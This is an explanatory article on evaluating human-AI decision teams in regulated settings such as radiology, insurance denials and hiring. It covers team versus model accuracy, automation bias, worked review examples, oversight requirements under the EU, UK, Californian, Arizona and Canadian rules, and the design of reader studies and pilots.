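# Evaluating the human-AI team in regulated decisions: testing, responsibility, review records and failures of human oversight

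## What makes up a human-AI decision, and why a model's score does not describe it

A human-AI decision is a decision a person makes with the help of a machine-learning model. Radiologists read scans with software that marks suspicious regions, insurance staff refuse claims that a model has scored, and benefit offices and recruiters work through lists that a model has sorted. Laws or supervising authorities often set conditions on such decisions because a wrong one can harm someone's health or deprive them of income or a job. A common condition is that a human takes part. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that researchers in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production had studied how well people work with automatic aids for decades before current AI systems existed.

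The most readily available figure for judging such a decision is the model's score on a set of test cases. This score measures standalone performance, which is how often the model is right when no human acts on its output. But a patient or claimant receives a decision that a person has signed after looking at the output and believing or doubting it. Team performance is how often that final decision is right. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) cites a user study in which a better model lowered team performance.

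### The parts of the system

Gaube and colleagues work through the case of a head scan that may show acute bleeding. A model highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist or emergency clinician reviews the highlights, interprets the images and decides what to do for the patient. The model and the clinician both operate within the hospital's clinical protocols, image-storage system and rules for using the model. A further layer of oversight covers all of this: a senior radiologist audits decisions, and a clinical safety officer checks whether the model's performance drifts over time. One person can fill more than one of these roles. For example, a radiologist who corrects one report and then warns colleagues about a pattern of errors fills two.

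The operator is the person who works with the model's output and can change the decision. An operator who checks proposed decisions before they take effect is a reviewer. The interface determines what the operator sees, which might be a bare score, a marked image or a ready-written refusal letter. The procedure sets the other working conditions, such as which cases reach the operator, how many arrive per hour, and whether a disagreement needs a written reason. The operator, model, interface and procedure together make up the human-AI team. Changing the operator, interface or procedure can change the decisions even if the model stays the same.

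The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) states in a checklist on human intervention in automated decisions that the effectiveness of oversight depends heavily on how an organisation designs it and carries it out. *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (IMDRF, 2025), a set of ten principles from an international forum of medical device regulators, calls for assessing the human-AI team "rather than just the device in isolation". The assessment should cover factors such as users' skills, the potential for over-reliance and the device's level of autonomy.

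A human-AI team usually involves two organisations. Under the EU's AI Act, whose definitions appear on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. For example, the provider may be a software company and the deployer a hospital. The Act uses "operator" to cover providers, deployers, importers and the like, not the person at the screen. The provider can measure the model on its own test cases, but the deployer hires the reviewers, sets their workload and chooses which cases they see. Even an accurate standalone score from the provider cannot reflect those choices.

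### Four arrangements

People and models divide the work in four main ways, which are quickest to tell apart by asking what happens if the person does nothing.

Under *advice*, the human decides and the model's output is one input among several. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), a paper on the terminology of human involvement, gives the example of a judge with a risk score for reoffending. There is no decision until the judge rules. Under *approval*, the system drafts the decision, which takes effect only when a reviewer signs it, as when a claims examiner reviews a queue of proposed denials.

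In *monitoring*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, as a safety operator does with a fleet of warehouse robots. The change from approval to monitoring can look small on the screen. On an older scale of automation levels, which Baum and Laux discuss, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and one level up it gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that this step changes the human's causal role in kind, from a gate to a switch. A reviewer who falls asleep holds up decisions that need approval, but lets through every decision that goes ahead unless vetoed.

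With *no human*, the system decides and nobody can intervene before the decision takes effect. Somebody may still read the logs each week. Baum and Laux classify that as a delayed form of corrective involvement, since the reader can change how the system behaves in future, but no person took part in the decision for a claimant whose refusal went out on Monday. A delay alone does not put a decision in this category. If the deployer holds all decisions until a batch review on Friday, the reviewer can still stop each one.

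Much of the literature describes humans as in, on or out of the loop. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) defines these terms plainly. With a human in the loop, nothing happens without that person's approval. With a human on the loop, the system acts while the person receives status updates and gives guidance. With a human out of the loop, the system acts independently, perhaps after some initial instructions. *Humanwashing* (2026) objects to all of these terms. In control engineering, the loop is a real circuit between sensor and actuator, and engineers can extend it to include a person. A system that produces decisions from scattered sources of information has no such return path, so a reader learns little from the phrase about what the human controls. The objection seems right, and "can sign", "can veto" and "can do neither" are clearer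 descriptions.

An arrangement also applies to a particular decision, so one product can have several. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs its driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. Software for scans or claims can mix arrangements in the same way.

### The basic measures

Counting errors requires a reference standard, an independent way of establishing the right answer, such as a biopsy for a suspected tumour. Hiring often has no standard as reliable as that. With a reference standard, evaluators can measure sensitivity (the proportion of cases needing a flag that get one), specificity (the proportion of cases needing no flag that get none) and prevalence (the proportion of all cases that need a flag).

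Sensitivity and specificity can describe a model, an unaided person or a team. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) keeps separate error figures for the human, the AI system and the human-AI team. The first two figures are not enough to calculate the third, because the person and the model can reach an answer through their exchange that neither had proposed.

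An override is an operator's decision that departs from the model's recommendation. The AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overrides can be right or wrong, and so can acceptances. Over-reliance means accepting the model's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that people may under-rely because they overrate their own abilities or because past errors have made them distrust machines. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion.

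Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available information points against it, or to miss what the machine did not flag. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes Mosier and colleagues' description of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Wrongly following the machine is called a commission error, and overlooking a problem because the machine raised no alarm is called an omission error. In one experiment, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants often made omission errors when the software gave no alert. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, though its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their actions.

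Over-reliance is a count of how often people accept wrong outputs, and automation bias is one explanation for why they do. A reviewer who accepts a wrong flag because nothing in the file contradicts it adds to the count without showing bias. To isolate the bias, an experimenter needs to know what the person judged before seeing the output. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of computational pathology, adopts a proposal by Goddard and colleagues to count the cases in which a person changes a correct first judgment to match a wrong output. These cases can't be counted when operators see the output from the start, as many do in ordinary work.

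### Ten thousand cases

Suppose a deployer has 10,000 cases, of which 200 (2%) should be flagged, and a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The model correctly flags 180 of the 200 and misses 20. It also wrongly flags 980 of the other 9,800. Reviewers see only the 1,160 flagged cases, and a flag stands only if the reviewer accepts it. Fewer than one flag in six is correct, so a reviewer who thinks 90% means that nine flags in ten are correct will start the review with far too much confidence in them.

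Reviewer A accepts every flag. Reviewer B accepts 95% of the true flags and rejects 60% of the false ones. Reviewer C accepts 70% of the true flags and rejects 70% of the false ones.

| Who decides | True cases caught (of 200) | False flags left | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 180 | 980 | 90% | 90% | – |
| With Reviewer A | 180 | 980 | 90% | 90% | 0% |
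| With Reviewer B | 171 | 392 | 85.5% | 96% | 51% |
| With Reviewer C | 126 | 294 | 63% | 97% | 64% |

Reviewers see only flagged cases, so the team's sensitivity is the model's sensitivity times the proportion of true flags that the reviewer accepts. The model's score is the same with B and C, but the team's sensitivity is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 with B and 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63 with C. The team produces a false positive only when the model raises a false flag and the reviewer accepts it, so its specificity is 1 − 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.96 with B and 1 − 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.97 with C.

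Which reviewer is best depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Reviewer B dismisses 9 true cases that the model had caught and clears 588 false flags, about 65 for every true case lost. If a missed case does more than 65 times the harm of a false flag, Reviewer A gives the best results of the three, and the deployer is paying for a review that adds nothing. Reviewer C does better than B only if a missed case does no more than about twice the harm of a false flag, because C misses 45 more true cases than B and clears 98 more false flags. In cancer screening, few people would accept missing one more case to clear about two more false flags, but some might argue for it when a fraud flag stops a family's benefits.

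Simple summary figures don't show any of this. Overall accuracy, the proportion of all 10,000 decisions that are right, is 96.3% for C, 95.8% for B and 90% for A. C scores highest even though it leaves 74 of the 200 cases unflagged, and flagging nobody would score 98%. Override counts are no more reliable, because 93% of C's overrides are correct despite those missed cases.

Reviewers never see the 20 cases that the model missed, because the procedure sends them only flagged cases. The missed cases are among 8,840 unflagged ones, about one in 442. Review can remove false flags but cannot add true ones, so the team's sensitivity cannot exceed the model's 90%, and it drops below that if reviewers dismiss true flags. These misses look like omission errors, but the reviewers' psychology did not cause them, because the reviewers had no chance to catch them. No human takes part in deciding the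 unflagged cases, which make up 88% of the decisions, so the arrangement for those cases is not approval.

### Three questions to keep apart

Anyone who judges such a system needs to find out separately whether the model is accurate, whether the human-AI team is accurate, and whether a person really made the decision.

A provider's test can show how accurate the model is, so long as the deployer's cases resemble the test cases. To assess the team's accuracy, the deployer must measure the final decisions and have something to compare them with. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, argue that a deployer should keep a human-AI workflow only if it beats both the human alone and the model alone. If T is the team's result on a case, H the human's and A the model's, then the averages of T − H and T − A must both be above zero, or above whatever margin the deployer sets.

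Khosravi and Huo applied this test to 8,723 readings of chest X-rays and possible melanomas in six settings, using a score that rewards probabilities close to the truth. In all six, the assisted clinician scored higher than the clinician alone and lower than the model alone, though in two of the X-ray settings the gain over the unaided clinician was too small to distinguish from zero. The order was different on a coding benchmark, where people working with an AI agent passed 31.11% of tasks, people alone 18.89% and the agent alone 0.67%. The clinical data come from reader studies, in which clinicians judge the same cases with and without the AI, rather than from routine hospital work. Still, an evaluator who compared the team only with the unaided clinician would have seen a gain in all six settings and missed that the model scored higher alone.

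Neither score shows whether a person decided. Reviewer A may have studied each of the 1,160 files and agreed every time, or may have clicked through them in an afternoon, with identical results. Baum and Laux hold that someone who rubber-stamps decisions by clicking a required "approve" button is a necessary step in the causal chain but not an overseer. Data protection law has a similar principle. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes EU guidelines under which an organisation cannot escape the rules on solely automated decisions by "fabricating human involvement". Frequent overrides do not prove judgment either. A reviewer who rejected 60% of flags at random would match B's specificity of 96% and catch 72 of the 200 cases. Even if Reviewer C weighed every file carefully and decided each one, C still rejected 54 true cases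 that the model had found.

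## Finding out what the rules require of the human

A law that requires "human oversight" or "human involvement" may set any of several conditions, and a deployer who mistakes which one applies can collect the wrong evidence. Some rules set a performance test, which requires the final decisions of the human-AI team to be good enough. Others set a capability test, which requires a person to be able to oversee the system. Data protection laws set an involvement test, which requires a person to have really taken the decision. A few laws reserve certain decisions for a physician or another named person.

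The performance test applies to many decisions together, the capability test to the system and its oversight measures, and the involvement test to one decision about one person. A reader study therefore cannot prove that a doctor opened a particular patient's file, and decisions can be wrong even when a log shows that the files were opened.

### Performance: whether the team decides well enough

Regulators of medical devices come closest to requiring a performance test. A manufacturer has to show that its device is safe and works for its intended use, and if a clinician is meant to read the software's output, that use includes the clinician. The IMDRF principles therefore call for assessing the human-AI team as well as the device, as does a 2021 text from the US Food and Drug Administration and the Canadian and British regulators. Both texts are guiding principles and set no pass mark, so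 the manufacturer still has to choose a measure, a comparison and a margin, and persuade the regulator that they are adequate.

Only the results matter under a performance test, so a device could pass even if clinicians almost never disagreed with it, provided the final readings were accurate enough.

The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) requires something that resembles a performance test: health insurers must periodically review each tool's "performance, use, and outcomes". "Outcomes" could include the final decisions, but the guidance doesn't require insurers to compare doctors who use the tool with doctors who don't. An insurer could probably comply by checking the tool alone.

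### Capability: whether a person could oversee the system

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the most detailed capability test. It applies to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes many systems used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, the provider can build an oversight measure into the system, such as a screen that shows the evidence behind a score, or specify one for the deployer to carry out, such as a minimum number of reviewers on a shift. Both kinds of measure must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

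Paragraph 4 then lists what the system, as supplied, must enable the overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

Point (a) covers understanding the system's capacities and limits and monitoring its operation, including spotting anomalies. A benefits reviewer would need to know which kinds of claim the model handles badly. Someone would also need to look across cases, because a reviewer who sees one file at a time cannot notice that refusals have doubled.

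Under point (b), overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly where the system gives recommendations for people to act on. This is a weak requirement, because a person can be aware of a bias and still show it. A provider might argue that a page in the training manual meets it, and point (b) does not require the provider to measure how many wrong outputs reviewers catch.

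Point (c) is about interpreting the output correctly, using the tools and methods available. A reviewer who mistakes a model's 90% sensitivity for the chance that a flag is correct is misinterpreting the output, and showing the figure on screen without explanation contributes to the error.

Point (d) covers the power to override the system and the power to decide "in any particular situation" not to use it at all. A person can use the second power only if there is another way to decide the case. The provider can supply an override button, but the button loses much of its value if the deployer allows only three minutes per file.

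Point (e) covers intervening in the system's operation or halting it in a safe state, through a "stop" button or something similar. A safe state is fairly obvious for a warehouse robot, but for a system that drafts refusals it presumably means that no refusals go out and pending cases wait for a person.

All five points are about what overseers are *enabled* to do, so a system can satisfy paragraph 4 even if the reviewer on duty never opens a file. A provider's statement of conformity with Article 14 therefore does not prove that oversight took place. This is understandable in a rule aimed mainly at providers, who do not run the deployer's office, and Article 26(2) separately requires deployers to assign oversight to competent people.

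Paragraph 5 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Because this condition applies to each identification, it is an involvement test inside a capability article. The word "separately" suggests that a colleague who only countersigns the first person's conclusion does not count. EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, the fields where a false match may do the most harm.

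None of this is enforceable yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which include recruitment and public benefits. It postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU product-safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

### Involvement: whether a person took this decision

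Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Privacy Track's glossary entry *Automated Individual Decision-Making* lists the exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. The Article does not define "solely". The EU guidelines on "fabricating human involvement" reject the literal reading, under which one human signature would take a decision outside the Article.

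In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU made it harder still to avoid the rules on automated decisions, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused someone a loan, that person asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that it merely supplied scores, while its clients took the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was poor. The judges were also concerned that SCHUFA's argument would leave a gap in protection, because the lender often could not explain the score and the agency would not have to.

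The ruling means that a score provider can count as the decision-maker even when a client's employee signs each refusal. It did not specify how often clients must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. A provider of hiring or claims scores should therefore find out how its clients use them, because its own legal position may depend on that use.

The UK has written the involvement test into statute. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR, with full effect from 5 February 2026. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can specify by regulation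 what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

The Act also sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services, under which a decision is entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An officer who has a veto but never considers using it would be enough to pass this test, but that officer's involvement would probably not count as meaningful under Article 22A.

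The consequences of failing the test have also changed. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the reform as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*). Most solely automated decisions are now lawful if the organisation provides the safeguards. Article 22B still largely prohibits solely automated significant decisions that use health data or other sensitive categories of data. An organisation may make them only with explicit consent, or where a contract or law provides the basis and there is also a substantial public interest.

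A deployer that passes the involvement test still has other duties. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's public bodies written with the law firm Shoosmiths, explains that human review has two roles in UK law. It determines whether a decision is solely automated, and it is a compliance task in its own right. Many decisions outside the special rules still require human review and transparency.

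The ICO published draft guidance on 31 March 2026 that fills in the word "meaningful". According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (2026), the person involved should:

- assess and review the decision at a point where doing so can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
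- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The list is not exhaustive, and the ICO expects reviewers to apply it to every decision, so spot checks are not enough. If a deployer reviews one refusal in ten, the other nine have had no meaningful human involvement. The involvement must also come before the organisation applies the decision to the person. Designing the system or entering the data it processes doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

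In one of the ICO's examples, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. This counts as meaningful human involvement even though the machine started the process. In another example, a bank's system sets credit limits from customers' spending and repayment history, and a person looks at a case only if the customer complains. The decision has no meaningful human involvement because the person looks at it too late.

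The ICO's criterion that the review have "actual impact on the outcome" is harder to interpret, because a reviewer who agrees with the machine has changed nothing. Read together with the other criteria, it presumably means that the review could have changed the result. A high rate of agreement is then only a reason to look more closely. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) records that the regulator took a similar position years earlier, when it said that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with the system *and* could not demonstrate that they had genuinely assessed its outputs.

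The ICO's criteria are still a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and a July copy of the ICO's list of guidance in development gives "Winter 2026" for the final version. In November 2026, the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* still described the guidance as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, should come later, and Mondaq's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of Practice* does not expect it to take effect before 2027. The ICO announced in September 2026 that it would become the Information Commission at the end of that month, so the final texts may appear under the new name.

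Misclassification seems to be common. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many who automate recruitment are "likely relying on solely automated decisions". Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the employers did not realise this. We cannot estimate a rate for the whole economy from 30 employers, but an organisation that has never examined the question should not assume that it has the classification right.

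California's privacy regulations use a similar test to define the "automated decisionmaking technology" they govern when it is used for significant decisions about consumers. Technology meets the definition only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Under the definition, quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), human involvement requires a reviewer to know how to interpret and use the output, to review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and to have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Another law firm, Kegler Brown, points out that if any of these requirements is not met, the decision counts as one made without human involvement. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on it.

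The definition gives businesses a strong reason to document their reviewers' work, since a business that meets all three conditions is outside these particular rules. It also rules out the common shortcut of studying only the model's score and its explanation, because a reviewer who never looks at the rest of the file has not analysed the "other information that is relevant".

### Rules on who must decide

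Some laws specify who must make a decision. California's Senate Bill 1120, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), governs how health plans and insurers judge whether a treatment is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may deny or modify a request on that ground. Software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity or supplant the professional's decision-making. The professional must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. The law took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Proskauer's *This New Year, California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI*.

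A tool that never refuses a request could still "delay" care on medical grounds if it sends some requests to a slower queue. It is less clear whether software may approve a request by itself. The list of forbidden acts doesn't include approval, but the next sentence reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for a licensed professional. An insurer that wants automatic approvals would be relying on the first sentence despite the second.

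The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), effective after 30 June 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. This applies to claims and to direct denials of prior authorisation, which is the insurer's agreement to cover a treatment in advance. The director must use "independent medical judgment" and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". The enacted text does not mention AI. An Arizona House of Representatives summary of an earlier version shows that the bill once prohibited using AI to deny care on medical grounds and treated a denial without individual review as unprofessional conduct. The final wording is broader because it also applies to a director who copies a nurse's or contractor's recommendation, but it is looser because it allows a director to rely heavily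 on software, provided that they do not rely on it alone.

In Canada's federal government, the human's required role depends on the stakes of the decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete an impact assessment before putting a system into production, then apply the requirements for the resulting impact level. Under the original 2019 version, systems at the two lower levels could decide without direct human involvement, but a human had to make the final decision at the two higher levels. The US federal memo M-25-21 similarly requires oversight of high-impact uses.

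Canadian government departments find their level with a questionnaire, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The score reflects effects on rights, health, economic interests and ecosystems, how long those effects last and whether they are reversible. In a May 2024 version, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat told departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they did not know the right one. A department that knows little about its system could therefore end up at a lower level, with less human involvement.

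The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the Directive also applies to systems that only assist an officer who makes the final decision. Canadian departments therefore have less to gain than Californian businesses from arguing that a human was involved.

### The regimes compared

Most of these texts do not list acceptable proof, so the evidence column below is partly inferred from their wording. A "controller" is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data.

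| Regime | Who must comply | What is tested | Evidence likely to satisfy it | Date in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device principles (IMDRF) | Device manufacturers, through national regulators | Performance of the human-AI team | A reader study or similar test with intended users | Published 2025; not binding in themselves |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(1)–(4) | Providers of high-risk systems; deployers for measures left to them | Capability | Design documents, instructions, trials of the interface with real overseers | 2 December 2027 (Annex III uses); 2 August 2028 (regulated products) |
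| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Providers and deployers of remote biometric identification | Involvement of two people | Two separate confirmations of each match | 2 December 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Controllers, including score providers whose clients draw strongly on the score | Involvement | Proof that a person assessed the case and did not merely follow the score | 25 May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Controllers | Meaningful involvement | A record of how the person took part in each decision (ICO draft) | 5 February 2026 |
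| California privacy regulations | Businesses under the state's privacy law | Involvement, in three parts | Training records, proof of review, written authority to change decisions | Compliance by 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 1120 | Health plans and disability insurers | Decision by a competent licensed professional | The professional's name on the denial, and proof of review of the clinical file | 1 January 2025 |
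| Arizona HB 2175 | Health care insurers | Individual review and independent judgment by the medical director | The director's own reasons for each denial | After 30 June 2026 |
| Canada's Directive | Federal departments | Human involvement suited to the impact level | A published impact assessment; a human final decision at higher levels | April 2019 |

### One denial under the three tests

Suppose a patient is recovering from a stroke and her doctor requests two more weeks of inpatient rehabilitation. The insurer's model recommends denying the request, and one of the insurer's physicians reviews the recommendation. Over a year, the model recommends 1,000 such denials. A panel of specialists judging the cases afterwards would uphold 900 and overturn 100. The insurer's physicians, working without the model, would get 850 of the 1,000 right.

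No single law applies all three tests to this insurer. Software that supports an insurer's coverage decisions is generally not a medical device. Annex III of the AI Act covers public bodies' decisions on eligibility for healthcare, and risk assessment and pricing in health insurance. A private insurer's refusal to cover one treatment doesn't clearly fall under either category. Applying the three tests to the same denial can still show where they differ.

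In the first case, the system is good but the review is careless. The screen shows the full clinical record, the reasons for the recommendation, the model's known weaknesses and a working override button. The physicians sign each of the 1,000 denials within seconds of opening it. The system passes the capability test because it makes everything in Article 14(4) available to them. The team also passes a performance test that compares it with unaided physicians, since it gets 90% of decisions right and they get 85%. It would fail the stricter test that Khosravi and Huo propose, because it is only as accurate as the model alone.

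The denials fail the involvement test because no physician assessed the case or considered the relevant data, which the ICO's draft requires, or analysed the output, which California's definition requires. In Arizona the insurer would be in breach even if the person clicking was the medical director. In the UK the consequences are serious because the decisions use health data, and Article 22B prohibits solely automated decisions of this kind unless one of the narrow conditions applies. The insurer has been taking such decisions while believing it was running a human review.

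A careful reviewer may have to work with a poor system. In this example, the provider supplies a drafted refusal letter and a "sign" button, with no reasons and no information on the model's limits, and a reviewer who disagrees has to telephone the provider. The system fails the capability test on most points of Article 14(4). One physician still opens the patient's record elsewhere, reaches her own conclusion and telephones the provider. If she is the medical director, she has done what Arizona requires. It is doubtful whether her review meets the ICO's draft or California's definition, because both expect the reviewer to understand the system's output and nobody has given her the means to do so. A careful specialist nurse in her place might qualify under California's insurance law, depending on licence and competence, but not under Arizona's, which names the medical director.

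In the final case, careful physicians use the good system. They spend 20 minutes on each file, write their own reasons and overturn 150 of the 1,000 recommendations. This process passes the capability test and the involvement test, and it satisfies both states' insurance laws if the right professional conducts the review. But only 30 of the 150 overturned recommendations are wrong. The other 120 are correct denials that the physicians turn into approvals. Over the year, the team makes 70 wrong denials and 120 wrong approvals, so 81% of its decisions are right, a lower share than either the model or the unaided physicians would have achieved.

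Whether that fails a performance test depends on how the evaluator weighs the errors. Compared with the model alone, the physicians prevented 30 wrong denials but added 120 wrong approvals. Their review therefore does more good than harm if a wrong denial is more than four times as bad as a wrong approval, as it may well be for a stroke patient who needs the rehabilitation. The insurer could find out whether the review helps only by measuring its final decisions against an independent standard, and none of the involvement or insurance rules described here clearly requires it to do so.

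## Testing the human and the model together before use

Medical device regulators have published the most detailed advice on measuring final decisions, and an insurer or a benefits office could use most of it. In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts called for assessing the human-AI team in Principle 7 of *Good Machine Learning Practice*, but they did not specify a method.

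The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), draft guidance for manufacturers, matches the test to the software's role. If a device works largely by itself, a standalone test may provide most of the evidence. If it assists someone who interprets the output and decides, the manufacturer may need to show that the intended user with the device performs "the same or better than the operator alone or with another device". For software that helps clinicians read medical images, a reader study usually supplies the main evidence. Some devices need both kinds of test, presumably including a tool that files clearly normal X-rays by itself and marks up the rest for a radiologist.

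The FDA's question leaves out the comparison with the model alone, which Khosravi and Huo's test adds.

The document is still a draft. The FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency included it among its top priorities for fiscal 2027 in a list published on 1 October 2026. Like the draft, the final version will not bind manufacturers, because FDA guidance contains only recommendations. For devices built on generative AI, the agency is still collecting comments on a discussion paper it issued in August (FDA, 2026).

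More clinical software may not need device review. In January 2026 the FDA revised its criteria for which decision-support tools count as medical devices. According to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026), the agency removed a discussion of automation bias that had previously affected whether a tool counted as a device, and a day later it withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software. Tools that analyse medical images still count as devices. But a hospital that buys a tool outside the device rules can't assume that anyone has tested it with clinicians, and an insurer or employer has even less reason to.

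### Fixing the decision, the right answer and the comparison

The evaluator first writes down what the decision is, who makes it, what information they have, how quickly they must decide, and which answers they can choose from. Deciding whether a scan shows bleeding is different from deciding whether the patient should go to the front of the queue, and the same software might help with only one of these decisions.

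The test also needs a reference standard. If that is a biopsy, patients who did not have one may need a year or two of follow-up instead. A benefits office might ask two experienced adjudicators to decide each claim separately and a third to settle disagreements. The FDA recommends that the people who set the reference standard not see the device's output, and that the users not see the reference standard. If the adjudicators could see the model's recommendation, automation bias would pull their decisions toward it and make the model look better than it is. The developers should not see the test cases. The adjudicators' disagreement rate is also worth reporting. If they disagree on 15% of claims, a two-point difference between the team and the model may depend on who was on the panel.

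A full test has three arms: the human alone, the model alone and the team. All three should judge the same cases, since otherwise one arm may get easier ones. The model-alone arm takes little work, because it only requires running the software and scoring the output. The human-alone arm should represent current practice. If two radiologists now read every mammogram, a comparison with a single radiologist would overstate the software's benefit.

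The evaluator then freezes the model, the interface and the instructions, and records the software version used for each case. The test also includes the on-screen explanations because, the FDA warns, badly designed visual explanations could seriously mislead users. If the provider later changes the alert threshold or redesigns the screen, the old result no longer describes the human-AI team in use.

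Testers need to decide in advance how to handle cases that the software declines to process, because excluding them can make the software appear more accurate. The FDA illustrates this with two skin-disease apps that share a diagnostic model. App A appears more accurate than app B because it rejects more photographs as poor quality, but many of the rejected photographs may be good pictures of difficult cases. In a team test, the simplest rule is to pass these cases to the human without advice, as would happen in service, and count the results.

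### Choosing a design

The usual design in radiology is the multi-reader multi-case study, in which several readers judge the same cases. Every reader and every case appears both with and without the AI, so a strict reader or an unusually hard scan affects both sides of the comparison.

The second reading can immediately follow the first. The reader records an answer, sees the model's output and then confirms or changes the answer. This shows directly how often readers abandon a correct answer. But it also makes them think before they see the output, which few will do in ordinary work if it is on the screen from the start, so the study may underestimate over-reliance.

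A crossover study with a washout avoids the forced first answer. Half of the readers first see a case with the AI, and the other half first see it without. They swap after a gap long enough to forget the cases, often four weeks or more. Memory can still distort the result, particularly with striking scans or claim files, so the order has to differ between readers. People are also inconsistent. A reader who gives a different answer a month later may have followed the model or may just have changed their mind.

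Neither kind of study affects a real patient or claimant. To test the team on decisions that do, a deployer can randomise the use of AI in live work, usually as a pilot before general use. Software shows the recommendation in a random half of cases and withholds it in the rest, and a person decides every case. Randomising by case gives the most precise comparison, but operators may apply what they learned from the advice to cases without it. Randomising by operator or by office limits this carry-over but requires many more people.

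Before the pilot, the deployer can run the model on incoming cases without showing anyone the output. This measures how well the model performs alone on the deployer's mix of cases, at no risk to anyone.

### Recruiting readers and selecting cases

The readers in the test should be the people who will use the system, with the training they will get in practice. A study of six professors of radiology is weak evidence of how junior doctors will perform on a night shift, since they may gain more from good advice and be less able to spot bad advice. The FDA lists the user's skill level among the factors a subgroup analysis may need to cover, alongside patients' sex, age, race and ethnicity, the site and the equipment. It also suggests that drawing cases from at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate. The equivalent for a benefits system would be to test it in several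 offices, including a badly staffed one.

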